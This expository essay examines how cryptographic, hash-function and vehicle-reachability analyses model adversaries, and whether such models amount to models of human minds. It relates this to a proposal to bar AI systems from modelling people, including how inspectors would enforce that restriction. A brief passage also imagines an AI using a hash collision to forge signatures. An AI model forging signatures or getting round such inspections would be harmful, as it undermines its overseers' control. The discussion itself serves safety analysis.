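For example, let x = 77 and s = 10. Then y = 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77. If the prover picks r = 6, then u = 36. The prover answers bit 0 with 6 and bit 1 with 60, which is correct because 60² and 36 × 23 both leave the remainder 58. If y had no square root, u and uy couldn't both have square roots, so a cheating prover would fail each round at least half the time. The chance of passing twenty rounds would be at most about one in a million.

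The verifier gains nothing else, because it could have written a record alone that looks just like one from a real exchange. For example, it could choose the bit 1 and the answer 5, and then work out that u must be 58, since 58 × 23 and 5² both leave the remainder 25.

This must hold for every polynomial-time verifier, including one that departs from the instructions. Goldwasser and colleagues showed why with a different protocol, for proving that y has no square root modulo x. The verifier constructs numbers in a prescribed way and sends them to the prover, and the prover says which have square roots. An honest verifier already knows the answers, but a dishonest one could send 42 and learn whether 42 has a square root modulo x, which it may have been unable to compute.

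Under the definition in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992), the prover knows a square root of y if an efficient program, the knowledge extractor, can compute one by using the prover as an oracle. The extractor can present any partial conversation to the prover and read the next message. In the toy example, it takes the opening message 36, sends the bit 0 and receives 6. It then returns to the same opening message, sends 1 and receives 60. Dividing 60 by 6 gives 10, the secret root. A real verifier can't do this because it gets only one answer to each opening message.

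For provers that succeed only some of the time, Bellare and Goldreich let p be the probability that the prover convinces the verifier. They also set a "knowledge error" κ, which is roughly the chance of passing without any knowledge. Whenever p is greater than κ, the extractor must find the answer within an expected number of steps of at most

|x|ᶜ / (p − κ)

where |x| is the length of the input and c is a constant. A single round of the square-root protocol has a knowledge error of 1/2. The bound is then 4|x|ᶜ steps for a prover that succeeds 75% of the time and 100|x|ᶜ for one that succeeds 51% of the time. Repeating the protocol lowers the error.

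Earlier definitions had required nothing of provers that succeed too rarely, which Bellare and Goldreich thought was a mistake. It left a gap in proofs about larger protocols, such as those where one party hands over a secret only after the other has shown that it already has the secret. Goldreich later replaced the limit on expected running time with a strict limit on running time in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*.

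Bellare and Goldreich made no assumptions about the prover, which may have unlimited computing power. They also did not give the extractor the prover's private data or coin tosses, because they wanted to capture the knowledge that the conversation demonstrates, not everything the prover might know. In one of their applications, a computer stores x and y for each user, and Alice logs in by proving that she knows a square root of her y. Security requires only that whoever passes the test could also produce the root.

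### The program that nobody can write

Copying the definition for encryption does not work for a fixed hash function H. Under that definition, H would be collision resistant if every efficient algorithm had a negligible chance of outputting a collision.

SHA-1, for many years a standard hash function, produces 160-bit hashes. There are 2¹⁶¹ − 1 strings of up to 160 bits but only 2¹⁶⁰ possible hashes, so at least two of those strings, X and X′, have the same hash. A program a few lines long that prints X and then X′ outputs a collision almost at once, every time. Rogaway pointed out that such a program exists for every fixed hash function, whether or not anyone can write it down.

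Encryption escapes this problem because the challenger draws a new random key for each game. A program with one 128-bit key built in wins only if the challenger draws that key. Theorists usually protect hash functions the same way, by replacing the single function with a large family and letting a key pick one member. In the version that Mihir Bellare teaches, the challenger draws a key K and shows it to the adversary, which must find a collision for that member. His example of a family that fails hashes a number x to its remainder on division by K. The numbers x and x + K always collide, so one short program wins for every key. A good family has no such shortcut, and a program that relied on stored answers would need a separate collision for nearly every key.

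But SHA-1 has no key. Rogaway considered treating its starting constant as a key that NIST, the American standards institute, had drawn at random. He rejected the idea because NIST never claimed to have drawn anything at random, and because a method that found collisions with this constant would probably work with others too. When people call SHA-1 collision resistant, he argued, they mean that no efficient algorithm "known to man" outputs a collision. This seems impossible to state mathematically, because mathematics has no notation for what people know.

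Even "outputs a collision" needs a careful definition. *A Formula That Generates Hash Collisions* (2018) gives a formula that describes colliding messages for MD5, another hash function, without evaluating the function once. The messages are far too long to be useful. The formula counts as breaking MD5 if the game accepts answers in compressed form, but not if the adversary must write out both messages in full.

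### Rogaway's three kinds of theorem

Rogaway's solution was to keep the definition and reword the theorems. He distinguished three ways of stating that a protocol is as secure as the hash function H inside it.

| Form | Claim | With a fixed hash function |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | If an effective algorithm A for attacking the protocol exists, an effective algorithm C for finding collisions in H exists | Empty, because C exists anyway |
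| Code-constructive | If you know an effective A, you know an effective C | Informative, because the proof shows how to turn the code of A into the code of C |
| Black-box | If you possess effective means A of attacking the protocol, you possess effective means C of finding collisions | Informative even if nobody understands how A works |

The black-box form is the strongest, since anyone who has the code of A can also run it. Rogaway's examples of "effective means" include a sealed device, a large program and "having a brain in your head that does some task well". A black-box proof can therefore apply to a human attacker without any description of human thought.

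The hash-then-sign reduction already has this form, because C only has to run A. To state the result as an explicit reduction, the theorem must refer to the particular C constructed in the proof, not just assert that some C exists. The program that prints X and X′ is then irrelevant, because it isn't that C. The theorem is ordinary mathematics about two algorithms and their chances of success, and human knowledge matters only when someone applies it. Anyone who had a way to forge signatures without breaking the original signature scheme could run C and obtain a collision, so as long as nobody can obtain a collision, nobody has such a way to forge signatures.

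Rogaway expected some readers to be suspicious that he never defines when a hash function is collision resistant. He replied that concrete security doesn't define when any cryptographic object is secure. It states how well one attack does if another does well, and leaves people to decide what chance of a successful attack they can tolerate.

He also showed that a definition without keys is possible if the hash function comes in every output length n and a single program must attack all of them, because a finite program can't store infinitely many collisions. This requires the adversary to be "uniform", which means that it can't have a different piece of advice built in for each length. Many cryptographers want security against adversaries with such advice. Goldwasser and colleagues, for example, deliberately allowed it in their judges, to cover information picked up in earlier protocols.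 Adversaries with advice can have a collision built in for each length, so explicit reductions are still necessary.

### SHA-1 before and after 2017

The history of SHA-1 shows how the kinds of theorem differ in practice. NIST made it a standard in 1995. Finding a collision by brute force takes about 2⁸⁰ hash computations, but by 2005 cryptanalysts had a theoretical attack that required at most 2⁶⁹, according to *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024). This was roughly two thousand times fewer, but still more than anyone was prepared to pay for. In *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin (2015) found a collision in the function's internal component after ten days on a cluster of 64 graphics processors, though this was not a collision in SHA-1 itself.

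On 23 February 2017, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues announced two different PDF documents with the same SHA-1 hash in *The first collision for full SHA-1*. The computation took about 2⁶³ steps. They compared it to a year's work for 110 graphics processors, where brute force would have needed 12 million.

An existential theorem about SHA-1 signatures was true but empty in both 2016 and 2018, because a program that printed a collision existed all along. The explicit reduction was also true in both years, but in 2016 it gave people a reason to trust the signatures. Anyone able to forge them without breaking the underlying signature scheme could have produced a collision, and nobody had ever seen one. SHA-1 had not changed by 2018, but anyone could then write a collision-finding program by copying two colliding files into it, so the reduction no longer gave any assurance.

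Between 2005 and 2017, people knew a method for finding collisions in SHA-1 but had not found one. Rogaway's theorems cover this period because they limit running time. His collision finder C takes only slightly longer than the forger A, so anyone who could forge in an afternoon could also have found a collision in little more than an afternoon. The published method was far slower, so the theorem was still evidence against quick forgeries.

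Confidence in SHA-256, one of the replacements, rests on the same kind of evidence. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* lists a collision for a version cut down to 31 of its 64 steps. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) deals with the harder task of finding a message with a given hash, and reaches only 20 steps.

### Knowledge without motive

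For hash functions, the security argument again depends on human knowledge, because its premise is that nobody can produce a collision. If attackers' motives changed but their knowledge and computers stayed the same, neither the reduction nor its premise would change. The two colliding PDF files are as useful to a prankster as to a forger, and before 2017 neither could have made them, however strong the motive.

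An AI barred from modelling minds could therefore prove the hash-then-sign theorem without any information about people. To conclude that a real system is safe, it would also need the premise about collisions, which its operators could supply as a list of hash functions and the best published attacks on them. The AI would need a model of the researchers to predict what attacks they will find next, but not to use a list of those they have already found.

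The argument is weakest where it infers that nobody has a collision because nobody has published one. An intelligence agency might find a collision and keep quiet, and estimating the chance of that means considering who has been looking and why they might stay silent, which brings motives back into the analysis. But defenders can avoid the estimate by looking at the cost of the best known attack and replacing a function well before that cost becomes affordable. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 because theoretical attacks had exposed weaknesses in it, six years before the first public collision. Many companies went on using it, and Stevens and colleagues thought a key reason was that the attack still seemed too expensive to carry out. The companies misjudged how soon cheaper computation and advances in mathematics would change that, which was a mistake about attackers' capabilities rather than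 their motives.

Rogaway's phrase "human ignorance" is also too narrow for a defender, who needs to assume that no AI knows a collision either. An AI that found one could use it to forge a signature even if no human knew the collision. The black-box theorem already covers this case, since it applies to whoever or whatever has the means of attack.

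## How does worst-case reachability treat an opponent?

Worst-case reachability extends the capability-only approach from messages and computations to machines that move, such as aircraft, cars and robot arms. An engineer specifies how a machine can move and how strongly anything outside its control can act on it. A computer then works out every state that those influences could drive the machine into. The calculation represents the opponent only as a range of numbers, such as wind speeds of up to 10 metres per second.

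*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) shows how to compute a backward reachable set, which covers all of a vehicle's possible paths at once, whereas each simulation checks only one. The computation starts from a target set of states that count as failure. The backward reachable set contains every state from which some disturbance can force the system into the target set within a given time, whatever the controller does. For two aircraft, the target set might contain all states in which they are less than five miles apart horizontally, the minimum separation that American rules require. The backward reachable set then extends many miles in front of an aircraft but not far behind it, because aircraft always move forward.

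### The game and its equation

Let x be the state of the system, for example its position, speed and heading. The state changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x, u, d)

where u is the control, which the vehicle's software can set anywhere in a range U, and d is the disturbance, which can take any value in a range D. The function f describes the physics. A margin function l(x) measures how far a state is from failure, and is zero or negative inside the target set and positive outside it. Time t runs from −T up to 0, so at t = −30 there are 30 seconds left.

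The value function V(x, t) is the smallest margin the system reaches between time t and time 0 if the control keeps that margin as large as it can and the disturbance makes it as small as it can. Mitchell and colleagues proved that V solves a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

∂V/∂t + min{0, H(x, ∇V)} = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x)

H(x, p) = max over u in U of [ min over d in D of p · f(x, u, d) ]

∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state, and ∇V lists its rates of change with each component of the state. In the second line, p stands for ∇V, so p · f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. H is the best such rate the control can secure against the worst disturbance. Taking the minimum with 0 stops V from recovering after a failure. Without it, a vehicle that had driven into an obstacle and out the other side by time 0 would count as safe.

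Where V is positive, the controller can avoid failure for the time remaining, and where V is negative, it cannot guarantee that. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that this classification holds for specified dynamics, control limits, constraints and disturbance assumptions. If any of these is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies.

For a one-dimensional example, suppose an airship is x metres from a cliff. Its engines can move it at a velocity u between −8 and 8 m/s, and the wind can carry it at a velocity d between −10 and 10 m/s, so ẋ = u + d. The margin l(x) is x. In the worst case, the wind blows towards the cliff at 10 m/s while the engines push away from it at 8 m/s, so H = −2. The solution is V(x, t) = x + 2t. With 30 seconds left, t = −30 and V = x − 60, so the airship is in danger anywhere within 60 metres of the cliff.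 If the wind could reach only 7 m/s, H would be 1, the minimum in the equation would be 0, and the airship would be safe at any distance.

Now suppose the air is still and x is the distance to a second airship, whose hostile pilot can fly at up to 10 m/s in either direction along the same line. The equation ẋ = u + d and the ranges of its inputs are unchanged, and the danger zone is again 60 metres. Mitchell and colleagues state that the second input, d, can represent an adversary's control signal, a bounded disturbance or an uncertain quantity in the model. The game is zero-sum because the disturbance minimises what the control maximises, but the calculation does not include what the pilot actually wants.

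The 60-metre figure is more realistic for the pilot than for the wind. A pilot who wants to ram the airship may well fly at full speed for 30 seconds, but wind rarely blows straight at a cliff at full strength for that long. The method is even more pessimistic about fixed but unknown quantities, such as the airship's weight, because it allows them to jump from one moment to the next.

The order of the maximum and minimum in H gives the disturbance an information advantage. Suppose ẋ = ud, where the control u and the disturbance d can each be only −1 or 1. If d can depend on the current value of u, it can take the opposite sign, and x falls by 1 every second. If u could depend on d instead, it could take the same sign, and x would rise by 1 every second. Mitchell and colleagues give the disturbance what they call a nonanticipative strategy, which can respond to the control's past and present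 values but not its future ones.

The controllers being checked respond only to the current state, but a game with that information pattern is harder to turn into an equation of this kind. Giving the disturbance more information can make the unsafe set too large but never too small, so it cannot cause a safety check to miss an unsafe state. The difference is often small. According to Carnegie Mellon University's Intent Lab, a robotics group, the disturbance's advantage disappears when the control and the disturbance act on the system separately, as in the airship example. Otherwise, it makes the unsafe set slightly larger.

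Engineers can use the solution while the vehicle is running. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a domain expert specifies the failure set, and the method computes a safety monitor, V, and a policy that does as much as possible to avoid failure. Any other software can then drive the vehicle, and the safe policy changes the software's actions only when V shows that they are unsafe.

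*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, attributes much of the method's practical appeal to the numerical tools available. These tools work on a grid of states that grows exponentially with the number of components in the state. With 100 values for each component, three components need a million grid points and five need ten billion. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could study systems with up to three components interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible. *HumanHalo* (2025), which concerns small drones flying among people, still described the computation needed to solve the full worst-case game between a person and a drone as exponential.

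### A safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an alternative to proving safety by road testing. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a self-driving car causes at most one death in a billion hours, and that this driving would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

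One of the rules sets the minimum gap behind another car in the same lane. It assumes that the lead car may suddenly brake as hard as a_max,brake. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and may accelerate by up to a_max,accel in the meantime. It then brakes by at least a_min,brake until it stops. If the rear and front cars start at speeds v_r and v_f, the minimum safe gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

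or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the lead car covers while stopping. This is a simpler game than the one in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, because the rear car follows a fixed response and only the lead car's braking is uncertain.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car accelerates by at most 2 m/s² and brakes by at least 4 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs 31²/8, or about 120.1 metres, to stop, for a total of about 135.4 metres. The safe gap is this total minus the lead car's own braking distance.

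| Lead car's hardest braking | Distance the lead car covers | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 75.0 m | 60.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 56.3 m | 79.1 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45.0 m | 90.4 m |
| Instant stop | 0 m | 135.4 m |

If every car is 5 metres long and keeps the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,280 cars an hour under the 8 m/s² assumption but only about 770 if the lead car may stop instantly. This illustrates the problem of conservatism, in which allowing for a wider range of disturbances makes a real event less likely to fall outside that range but restricts what the vehicle can do. A lead car can stop almost instantly if it hits a stationary lorry. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that a car that allows for an instant stop must treat every car in front as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible.

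A car can't always guarantee that it won't be hit, for example when other cars surround it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remarked that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot, so they aimed for a car that never causes an accident. They based this aim on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), allows a driver to make reasonable assumptions about the worst that other drivers will do.

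*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) claims that RSS removes the need to estimate road users' intentions because it considers the worst case. This is true of the car on the road, which applies the same formula whether the driver in front is avoiding a child or trying to cause a crash, but not of the people who choose the formula's parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that these parameters are assumptions about behaviour, since the lead car may be physically able to brake harder than a_max,brake, and argued that regulators should set them. A limit of 8 m/s² therefore depends partly on what society thinks drivers may expect of one another.

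### Bounds from physics and bounds from conduct

Limits on an opponent's actions can come from physics, which depends on things like tyres, engines and muscles, or from expected conduct, which depends on what people usually do or what the law expects of them. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines both kinds of limit for human-driven cars. The "admissible control set" contains every acceleration the car can physically achieve, and the "control-intent set" contains those its driver is likely to use in the near future.

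Yang and colleagues use these sets to compute forward reachable sets, which contain everywhere the other car could be at each future moment. Forward sets quickly become very large. A person who can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 13 square metres after one second, and of about 314 square metres after five. Because of this growth, engineers usually keep the time horizon short and recompute the set often, according to *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023). Backward sets are less conservative because they account for how the self-driving car can react, but they are still too conservative.

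Yang and colleagues' software estimates the control-intent set by recording each acceleration of the other car and fitting the smallest ellipse around the recorded values. If a later acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the software enlarges the ellipse. In simulations and road experiments, the method made driving more efficient and more comfortable for passengers. However, if a driver cruises gently for five minutes and then brakes hard, the braking falls outside the ellipse just when the prediction matters most. Yang and colleagues show that the method is compatible with worst-case analysis if the initial data include the worst-case accelerations. But since the ellipse never shrinks, it then covers the worst case from the start, and the method is as conservative as worst-case analysis.

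*HumanHalo* assumes limits on how fast people can move and accelerate, and guarantees safety only for motions within those limits. Other systems save computation by not forecasting people's movements while the robot runs. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026), for robots that move indoors among people, looks up reachability values computed in advance.

### What prediction gains and loses

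Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, compared bounds based on a car's full physical limits with narrower bounds based on its predicted behaviour. They treated the other car as the pursuer in a chase, even though its driver was only trying to get through a junction. Using a prediction algorithm trained on real traffic, they grouped accelerations and turning rates into six driving modes, such as slowing down or turning left. They reasoned that a car turning left is unlikely to turn right suddenly, so they solved the equation once for each mode, and once more for the car's full physical limits.

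In Li and colleagues' simulations of a T-junction and a roundabout, the cars came within a metre of each other 55 times when neither had a safety controller. This fell to 2 times with a controller using the physical bounds and 4 with one using the predicted bounds. In five of the six test cases, the car using predictions also kept closer to its planned path. In one roundabout case, it strayed by at most 7.2 metres, compared with 16.6 metres under the physical bounds. In the sixth case, it strayed by up to 16.7 metres rather than 4.0, because avoiding the other car took it to a kerb, and the controller for avoiding kerbs then pushed it further off course. The simulated human driver followed the predicted path exactly, so these results show the value of perfect predictions.

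A robot can also widen its predictions when they start to fail. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, modelled a walking person as someone who roughly takes the shortest route to a goal. The probability that the person at x takes a step u is proportional to

exp(β Q(x, u))

where Q is minus the total distance to the goal if the person starts with that step. Other researchers often interpret β as the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues used it as the robot's confidence in its own model. If a step makes the route half a metre longer than the best step does, it is about 148 times less likely when β is 10, but almost equally likely when β is 0.05.

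The robot updates its estimate of β as it observes the person. In an invented example, it starts with equal probability on these two values, and the person can only go straight to the goal or take that half-metre detour. If the person takes the detour, the probability that β is 0.05 rises to about 99%. The robot then predicts a much wider spread of movements and keeps further away.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying through the same space, with a collision threshold of 1%. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, a drone that kept updating β, its confidence in the human model, generally stayed further from them and reached its goal sooner than one with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, updating β made little difference. Neither fixed value produces a full worst-case set,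 so the experiment does not compare using a human model with using none.

In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) compared controllers that predict human behavior with one that assumes a worst-case human. A simulated robot arm and a simulated human arm each had to reach one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles, without colliding. The human arm estimated which object the robot was reaching for and, if it seemed to be the same kind as its own, switched to the other kind. The worst-case controller allowed for any action within the human arm's physical range. A second controller used a prediction of the human's movements, and a third, SLIDE, also predicted how the human would respond to the robot's plan. Pandya and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with each controller.

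| Controller | Size of the range it allowed for each human input | Collisions | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety controller | none | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Worst case | 20 | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Prediction | about 12.5 | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | about 8 | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the worst-case controller. It had 19 collisions and the worst-case controller had 14, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An exact worst-case solution would allow no collisions from states that it classed as safe, but this problem had far too many dimensions to solve on a grid, so Pandya and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the solution.

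They then tested SLIDE with people unlike those it had learned to predict. The collision rate was 1.8% with a stubborn person who never changed goals. It rose to 3.8% with an adversarial person who always went for the object the robot seemed to want, rather than giving way as SLIDE had learned to expect.

### Bounds against a hostile person

A bound on braking based on ordinary driving may fail only rarely in ordinary traffic, and engineers can estimate how often from records of real traffic. These records are a poor guide to how hard a driver will brake to stage a crash for insurance money. If the rear car keeps a gap of 79.1 metres because it assumes the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is about 11 metres too short. If the rear car then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary front car at about 34 km/h. A bound based on what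 the car can physically do is as reliable against a hostile driver as against a careful one, provided engineers have measured the car correctly.

A defender could use conduct bounds for ordinary road users and physical bounds for anyone who might be hostile. This would avoid much of the conservatism, but assigning drivers to these groups would require a judgement about their motives.

A mind-blind AI could solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation for any ranges its operators supplied. Physical ranges would come from engineering data, and the AI could use a regulator's figure, such as 8 m/s², without knowing how it was chosen. Fisac and colleagues' model would be much harder to permit, because it represents people as pursuing goals more or less efficiently. The ellipse in Yang and colleagues' method is a borderline case. It contains only accelerations, but its purpose is to predict what a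 person will do, so it counts as a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's broad sense.

To enforce the restriction, inspectors would have to check both which equations the AI solves and where the numbers in them came from. Checking the equations alone would not be enough, because predicting human movement can also be formulated as a Hamilton-Jacobi problem, as in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019).

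## Does any of these adversaries count as a model of a mind?

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several definitions of treating something as having a mind or a goal, and whether these adversaries count depends on the definition. A more practical test, suggested by the proposed ban on human models, is whether a model contains information about people that an AI could use to manipulate them.

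An adversary model defines a range of permitted behaviour, such as every message the Dolev-Yao attacker could send or every wind speed between −10 and 10 m/s. An analysis may also identify one behaviour in that range as the worst case, such as Lowe's attack or a wind that always blows towards the cliff at full strength. Several of the tests give different results for the range and the worst case.

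### Beliefs, desires and goals

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a method of prediction called the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. A chess player, for example, usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so an observer who assumes that the player wants to win can rule out the rest. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts really has beliefs.

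Dennett also required the method to add something to what the observer already knew. For example, saying that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there correctly predicts that it won't move, but the observer already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit.

The Dolev-Yao model doesn't assume that the attacker, Mallory, wants to succeed. Mallory may forward Bob's reply to Alice, encrypt the same nonce a thousand times or do nothing, and a security proof has to allow for all of these. Learning that Mallory wants money doesn't let an analyst exclude any of them from the proof. The polynomial-time model doesn't assume a goal either, and its adversaries include algorithms that answer 0 to every question. So the intentional stance doesn't help predict the range of behaviour in either model.

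Attributing desires to the wind works better with a worst case. Someone who thinks of the wind as wanting to wreck the airship will correctly guess that the calculation settles on 10 m/s towards the cliff, but this predicts the calculation's result, not the weather. Anyone who knows that the software looks for a minimum could make the same prediction from what Dennett called the design stance, which relies only on what a thing is built to do.

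Everyday psychology explains an action by a belief and a desire that together caused it. Some explanations mention a goal but no belief or desire. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) gives two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" states a goal, while "It wanted to be on the other side" attributes a state of mind.

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra think that infants start with explanations like the first answer, and call this way of understanding actions the teleological stance. Gergely's *What should a robot learn from an infant?* describes an experiment in which twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then took the obstacle away. The infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight across, even though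 the straight path was new to them. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. Other infants, who had first watched the circle jump with nothing in its way, looked equally long at both.

Gergely concluded that infants expect an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient means that its surroundings allow. They can infer the goal, the action or the constraints on the agent from the other two. In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely argue that these inferences don't require a concept of mental states, because they concern only how things are and how they could be. They think that even adults usually consider mental states only when they have reason to believe that someone is mistaken about the facts.

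When an intruder copies worthless files from a decoy server, a defender can explain this only by assuming the intruder falsely believes the files are real. None of the three adversary models includes such beliefs. The Dolev-Yao attacker's knowledge is a set of messages and keys, which can't be true or false, and the disturbance in a reachability calculation responds to the vehicle's actual state. An individual algorithm might store a false statement, but that doesn't affect whether it counts as a polynomial-time adversary.

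The teleological stance fits the adversaries better. Each has something like a goal, which is to violate the security property or reach the failure set, and each has constraints on how it can act. But the stance also expects efficient action, and the Dolev-Yao model doesn't require this, so its attacker may take unnecessary steps. The worst-case disturbance does meet the expectation, because it reduces the safety margin as much as its limits allow. It is therefore goal-directed, but only in a weak sense. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) describes the teleological stance as "non-mentalistic".

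Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation. They started with a model of how an agent with a given goal would plan its route through a maze, allowing for some mistakes. They then used Bayes' rule to work backwards from the agent's movements to its goal:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

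In three experiments, the model predicted people's own judgements about the goals of animated figures with what Baker and colleagues called surprising accuracy.

Suppose, in an invented security case, that an intruder is equally likely to be after payroll money or product designs. An intruder after money opens the payroll server next 80% of the time, and one after designs does so 10% of the time. If the intruder opens the payroll server, then by the formula the probability that money is the goal rises from 50% to about 89%. A capability-only model can't support this inference, because it lists opening the payroll server as possible without giving a probability for either kind of intruder. Fisac and colleagues' model of a walking person gives such probabilities, so a robot could use it to infer where someone is going.

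### Formal tests of agency

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour alone. They describe a device by how it responds to each input, and an agent by what it tries to achieve. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability that descriptions of that kind give to the observed behaviour. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a network made up of a very large number of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win" is a short description of what the network does.

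Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons, while a device chose its next move from its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. If the triangle moves ten cells in a straight line towards one balloon and away from the other three, their formulas give a probability of only about 87% that it is an agent, because a device that follows the rule "keep going" is also a simple description. If it instead faces a different situation at each of the ten steps and always makes the best move towards that balloon, the odds that it is an agent are about 24,000 to 1.

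This test needs an actual sequence of actions, so it can't be applied to a range of permitted behaviour. It can be applied to Lowe's attack, where Mallory's messages are much easier to explain as steps towards posing as Alice than as fixed responses. The worst-case wind is more like the thermostat, because "always blow towards the cliff at 10 m/s" is about as simple as "keep the margin as small as possible".

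Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that behaviour alone can be misleading. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If a thermostat's heater were altered so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent.

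The program that prints a stored SHA-1 collision wins the collision-finding game every time. Like the rock, though, it isn't an agent in this sense, because it would print the same two strings if the hash function were different. A polynomial-time adversary can therefore win without being an agent.

The worst-case wind is more like the thermostat. If an engineer reverses the direction in which a positive d pushes the airship, a fixed setting of −10 m/s blows it to safety. Software that solves the equation again changes the setting to 10 m/s. On this definition, the wind setting is an agent only together with the calculation that produced it. Likewise, Lowe's attack is an agent only together with a tool that looks for a new attack after someone repairs the protocol.

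Later work measures how goal-directed a system is instead of sorting systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare predictions based on a particular goal with random guesses. Their score is

average log-probability of the system's choices under the best goal-based model − the same average under random guessing

The goal-based models cover every level of competence, so a system can score above zero even if it pursues its goal badly. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and if it moves at random, it scores 0.

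If the wind can blow each second at 10 m/s either towards the cliff or away from it, the worst case over 30 seconds scores about 20.8, the maximum for 30 two-way choices. A wind that always blew away from the cliff would score the same, because the measure treats minimizing a quantity like maximizing it. MacDermott and colleagues noted that a negative score might suit minimizing better. The range of permitted winds has no score. Assuming that every wind is equally likely would give it a score of zero, but worst-case analysis makes no such assumption.

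*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. This method also requires a particular policy to measure.

### An opponent who wants the defender to fail

The best argument that these adversaries have goals comes from game theory. Let J(u, d) be the defender's result when the defender does u and the adversary does d, with higher numbers better for the defender. A worst-case guarantee is a claim that

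J(u, d) ≥ c for every permitted d

This is true exactly when the smallest value of J(u, d) is at least c. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the adversary's payoff is −J(u, d). An adversary who plays perfectly therefore chooses the d that makes J smallest. So preparing for the worst case is the same calculation as preparing for a perfect opponent who wants the defender to fail.

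In this invented example, a company has one guard and might face three kinds of intruder. The table shows its losses in thousands of pounds.

| Guard's position | Theft of cash | Copying of records | Fire | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | 10 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Gate | 50 | 30 | 45 | 50 |

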